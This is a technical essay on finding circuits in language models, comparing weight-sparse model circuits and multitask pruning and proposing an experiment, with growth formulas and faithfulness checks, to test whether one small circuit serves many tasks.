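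Gao and colleagues took these averages over the whole training text rather than over prompts for one task. This is a stricter test than patching. In one task, for example, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching would supply that name, so the search could leave out the part of the circuit that copies it, but fixed averages do not supply it. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard, which replaces the value of each unit outside the circuit with values it takes on other text.

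Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights were worse at predicting code. The researchers have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

It isn't clear how well the findings apply to ordinary models, but some evidence is encouraging. One sparse model decides how to close nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Such lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

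### Whether the sparse circuits share parts

Gao and colleagues describe the circuits for different tasks as disentangled, but they don't report how much those circuits overlap. Their small size doesn't rule out overlap, because 20 small circuits could all use the same few units. Four parts of the circuit for closing strings have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine, so those parts may also serve other behaviours through the other 32. The researchers also say that, especially in more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several units that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

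A single weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty and presents training with few nonzero weights as a way to address it. It found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models. A weight that can be explained on its own may still serve more than one task.

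Sparse models would be a good place to look for a universal circuit, whether or not the circuits for different tasks share parts. Suppose a model with 0.9 million nonzero weights had 20 task circuits of 1,000 edges each. Even if the circuits shared no edges, their union would contain only 20,000, or about 2% of the nonzero weights. The averages used as replacement values come from general text, so they would suit every task, unlike the values used when Mondorf and colleagues merged their string-editing circuits. The union could still fail because of interference between the circuits, as some of those merged circuits did.

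## An experiment that would test for a universal circuit

Nobody seems to have published a search for one small circuit that covers many language tasks, with the model's weights left unchanged and a score reported for each task. Rai and colleagues came closest with a mixture of four tasks, but they reported only an average over the mixture. The experiment proposed here combines published methods for similar problems.

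### One mask for nine tasks

Xia and Shin (2021), in *Pruning Pretrained Encoders with a Multitask Objective*, pruned BERT with one mask shared across nine language tasks. They trained the model on all nine at once while pruning it, and gave each task its own output layer. Pruning reduced the transformer layers to 7.6% of their original size. For comparison, they also trained nine separate models on one task each and pruned them to the same size.

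The shared model averaged 71.2 points and the separate models averaged 58.2. One task with little training data, rating how similar two sentences are, accounts for 8 points of the 13-point gain in the average. The score on that task rose from 14.4 to 86.3. Despite its higher average, the shared model did worse on questions about a passage, scoring 54.2 compared with 64.4 for the separate model.

*PARP* (2021) describes a similar experiment with speech models and ten languages. In one of two settings, a shared mask gave fewer errors than separate masks when it removed 60% to 80% of the weights. It gave slightly more errors at other sparsities in that setting, and at all sparsities in the other setting.

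Both studies also trained the weights, which makes the choice of mask less informative. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trained only a random 1% of a language model's weights, mostly on mathematics problems. Training with nearly all of the 20 random masks worked at least as well as training every weight, and the masks overlapped no more than expected by chance. The other 99% of the weights stayed in the model, so these masks are not circuits, but the result is a good reason to keep every weight frozen in the proposed experiment.

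### Searching for the worst case

The goal is to find the smallest circuit whose faithfulness is at least 1 − e on every training task. For example, if e is 0.2, faithfulness must be at least 0.8 on each task. If only the average had to meet this threshold, the search could leave faithfulness low on a difficult task whenever the same number of edges would help several easier tasks more.

The search could use Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, which uses gradients to train a number for each edge. At each training step, the method adds random noise to this number and converts the result to a value between −0.1 and 1.1. It then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many edges end up fully on or fully off, while those in between provide gradients for adjusting the numbers.

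To control the circuit's size, they add a penalty:

size penalty = a × (target − s) + b × (target − s)²

Here s is the share of edges removed so far. The target rises during training, and a and b also rise while the circuit is too large. The rest of the loss measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's.

For several tasks, the loss would become:

loss = q_1 × L_1 + … + q_n × L_n + size penalty

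L_1 is the circuit's error on the first task and q_1 is that task's weight. Every few steps, the search would increase the weights of the tasks furthest below 0.8. For example, if a circuit scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 on three tasks, its average is 0.75, but only the third task is below 0.8, so that task's weight should rise.

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used weights of this kind in *DRPruning* to prune Llama2-7B for seven sources of text. They warn that an unrestricted search for the worst case can lead to training only on the source with the highest loss. To prevent this, they limit how far the source weights can move and measure each source's loss against a target for that source. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, their method raised Wikipedia's share of the training data from 4.5% to 18.4%. Compared with using a fixed mixture, the loss was 0.123 lower on Wikipedia and 0.030 higher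 on computer code. They trained the model's parameters as well as the mask, so only the scheme for weighting sources carries over to a frozen model.

The researchers would run the search at several sizes and record the smallest circuit that passes. They should start it from several different masks, including the union of the separate task circuits. They could also start from EAP-IG scores averaged over the tasks. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that Edge Pruning converged faster when one team started it from EAP-IG scores.

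### Tasks and scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) is a good source of tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced it to compare ways of finding circuits. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic (addition and subtraction), multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the ARC science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, so everyone runs the same ablation. The benchmark also has a private test set, whose IOI prompts include names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

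GPT-2 small is too weak for this experiment. It answers 6% of the colour questions correctly and none of the addition problems. Arad and colleagues consider only combinations of model and task in which the model gets at least 75% right, so IOI is the only task they consider for GPT-2 small. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in the shared task with results on all four tasks.

Four tasks are too few to show how a circuit grows, and two of them are multiple-choice, so their circuits may share parts that deal with the format. Adding Hanna and colleagues' ten formal and functional tasks and Kisako and colleagues' tasks on arithmetic and sentence structure would bring the total to about 20. The researchers would have to drop any tasks that Llama cannot do, such as the word problems.

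They would then group the tasks into families, such as grammar, arithmetic and recalling facts. In each run, they would leave out one whole family and a few tasks from the others, find a circuit on the remaining tasks, and score it on the tasks they left out. A good score on new prompts from the training tasks would show only that the search didn't overfit to particular sentences. An unrelated task is a harder test because the search couldn't select edges for it.

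For this test, the benchmark's data are more useful than its summary scores. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and measure the area under the curve, or the area between the curve and 1. Sizes run from 0 to 100% of the model's edges, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges have little effect on either area. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% upwards, the area between the curve and 1 would be only about 0.03, compared with around 0.7 for random circuits. Researchers testing for a universal circuit should therefore report faithfulness at each size for each task.

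The shared task would need only a small rule change to include this test. Teams currently submit a separate circuit for each task. A new category could require the same circuit for every task and rank entries by their worst score on any one task.

### How fast the circuit should grow

The most informative result would be a plot of the size of the smallest passing circuit against the number of tasks. The researchers could search on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tasks and repeat each search with several random selections of tasks, since some tasks need larger circuits than others. If the circuit found for eight tasks is smaller than the one found for four of those eight, the four-task search must have missed a smaller circuit.

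Simple arithmetic gives a curve to compare this with. Suppose every task has a circuit with a share p of the edges, and the circuits have nothing systematic in common. An edge stays outside one circuit with probability 1 − p, and outside all n with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

expected size of the union = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Now suppose that all the circuits share a core with a share c of the edges, and that each adds a share r chosen independently from the rest:

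expected size of the union = c + (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − r / (1 − c))^n)

The table compares circuits that each contain 5% of the edges. In the last column, 4% of the edges are shared by all the tasks and 1% are specific to each task.

| Number of tasks | Union with no common core | Union with a 4% core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 22.1% |
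| 50 | 92.3% | 43.1% |

If the tasks' circuits share no common core, their union for 50 tasks is nearly the whole model. A large core makes the union grow more slowly, but it still grows because each task adds some edges.

The 4% core is also an optimistic assumption. It implies that two circuits overlap by about 0.67, while Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.11 between tasks in larger models. If each circuit has 5% of the edges, an overlap of 0.11 corresponds to a core of about 0.8%. The union would then contain about 36% of the edges for ten tasks and 89% for 50. Most of the circuits Hanna and colleagues found had fewer than 5% of the edges, so the actual unions would be smaller.

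A joint search might find a much smaller circuit than these curves predict. Each task can have many good circuits, and a search that scores all the tasks together can choose the ones that share the most edges. Rai and colleagues found circuits for pairs of tasks that were no larger than the circuits for each task alone. But a union of the predicted size might fail because its circuits interfere with one another, and the search would have to add or remove edges to fix that.

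### Comparisons with other circuits

To control for size, the researchers should compare the joint circuit with random circuits of the same size. These should be built from complete paths through the model, because most randomly chosen edges would not connect the input to the output, and the joint circuit would beat them too easily. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built random circuits this way in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They drew 100 at each size and tested whether a known circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. The known circuits for IOI and Greater-Than passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so the comparison is necessary but not very demanding.

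The union of the separate task circuits is a better standard. If the joint circuit is no smaller than the union, the joint search found no extra sharing. If the union is large enough for a fair comparison but does worse, interference is the likely reason.

The researchers should also run the same search on ordinary text instead of the tasks. A circuit that predicts text well might perform the tasks without being selected for them, as pruned models partly do. Chen, Frankle and colleagues found that transfer improved only marginally when they trained BERT on ordinary tasks as well as hidden-word prediction before pruning it. If the text circuit matches the joint circuit on tasks left out of the search, the joint circuit's success on them probably comes from parts the model needs for text in general.

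Running the shared core alone would test whether the common parts are enough to perform the tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues did this with two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with solved examples. The circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and those shared edges alone performed significantly better than chance. Both circuits were for the same task, so a core shared across 20 tasks would probably perform worse.

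The core should consist of edges rather than components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the strict core for copying words in Pythia-1.4B performed badly even though it included all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer.

### Checks on the search and the scoring

Since repeated searches often return different circuits, the experiment needs a way to tell which edges are stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search on many random subsets of the prompts and count how often it selects each edge. They keep an edge if it appears in more than a share v of the runs and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it. For edges with a decision, they can guarantee with high confidence that the decision would survive a limited number of changes to the dataset:

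number of changes = log(1.5 − v) / log(d), rounded down

Here d is the probability of dropping each prompt from a run. If v and d are both 0.9, the guarantee covers four changes. On IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with the same or higher accuracy.

Each run could drop whole tasks instead of prompts. With v = 0.9, a guarantee against replacing even one task would require dropping at least 60% of the tasks in each run, leaving about eight of 20. The guarantee would cover whether an edge stays in the circuit, but not whether the circuit can do the new task.

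The researchers should also score the circuit under different ablations, using values from altered prompts, averages over general text, and zeros, since altered prompts can make the test easier. Shi and colleagues found that removing the known circuits for IOI and Greater-Than did more damage than removing the entire model when they used altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. The damage from removing a circuit therefore can't by itself show that the circuit matters most.

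All scores should use only the selected edges, since restoring every connection of the selected components could bring back much of the model. The researchers should also repeat the search with whole components and with neurons, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much less sharing between tasks among neurons than among components.

The researchers could compare circuit sizes across these searches using the benchmark's weighted edge count. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a fraction of a component's output as the same fraction of those edges. For example, half the output of a head with ten outgoing edges would count as five edges.

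Shi and colleagues also developed a test for unnecessary edges. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and measure how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how much change to expect from an edge that does nothing useful. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has no greater effect, that edge is probably unnecessary. The known IOI circuit could lose about 20% of its edges, and the Greater-Than circuit about 50%, with little effect on faithfulness. Unnecessary edges would distort the growth curve, so researchers running the experiment should remove them before measuring the circuit's size. In a joint circuit, an edge is unnecessary only if none of the tasks needs it.

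Their strictest test checks whether the circuit is as likely as the full model to do better on a random prompt. The circuits in two models compiled from programs passed, but none of the four known circuits from trained models did. Failing this test would not be a good reason to reject a universal circuit, because the single-task circuits from trained models fail it too.

### What each result would mean

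The score on the training tasks can't distinguish a general mechanism from a composite circuit. The table shows which results would.

| Measurement | General mechanism | Composite circuit | No universal circuit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score on the training tasks | At least 1 − e within the size limit | At least 1 − e within the size limit | Below 1 − e at every allowed size |
| Size as tasks are added | Levels off early | Keeps growing with each new kind of task | Passes the limit |
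| Tasks left out | High scores, even on unrelated tasks | High scores only on close relatives | Not applicable |
| Removing the edges that matter most for one task | Damages most tasks | Damages mainly that task | Not applicable |

The results could be mixed if the circuit has one general mechanism for arithmetic and a separate one for grammar. It would then grow in steps as the researchers added new families of tasks. The circuit's size could also level off simply because it already included most of the model, as the union of 50 independent circuits would. Levelling off at 8% of the edges would therefore be much stronger evidence for a universal circuit than levelling off at 80%.

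A failure to find a universal circuit would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed one. The researchers could first test the method on small models trained to do several tasks with a known common circuit. A negative result would be more convincing if the method reliably found common circuits of similar size in those models. Mueller and colleagues built a model with a known circuit, but only for IOI. On that model, the best method listed by Arad and colleagues ranked a true edge above a false one about 81% of the time. That is well above chance, but a search with this error rate could easily miss a few edges that a universal circuit needs.

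### Why no list of tasks is enough

The available task sets cover only a small part of what language models do. Shi and colleagues used two tasks in GPT-2 small, two in small transformers, and two in compiled models. The benchmark adds science questions, which are closer to ordinary use, but none of its tasks requires the model to write a paragraph, translate a text or follow a long chain of reasoning.

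Testing more tasks would help, but no finite number could prove the claim for every task. If researchers drew tasks at random from a defined collection and the circuit passed 20 in a row, they could be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 14% of that collection. The circuit would have to pass 59 in a row to lower that limit to below 5%. In practice, researchers choose tasks that have short answers and prompts that are easy to alter for the experiment, so these figures would not apply to language tasks in general.

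An experiment can support a universal circuit only for a stated set of tasks, or for a collection of tasks from which the researchers sampled fairly. If any dataset can count as a task, a circuit performs well on every task only if its top prediction matches the full model's on every prompt. Otherwise, someone could collect the prompts where the two predictions differ and define the model's predictions as the right answers, and the circuit would get every prompt in that dataset wrong.
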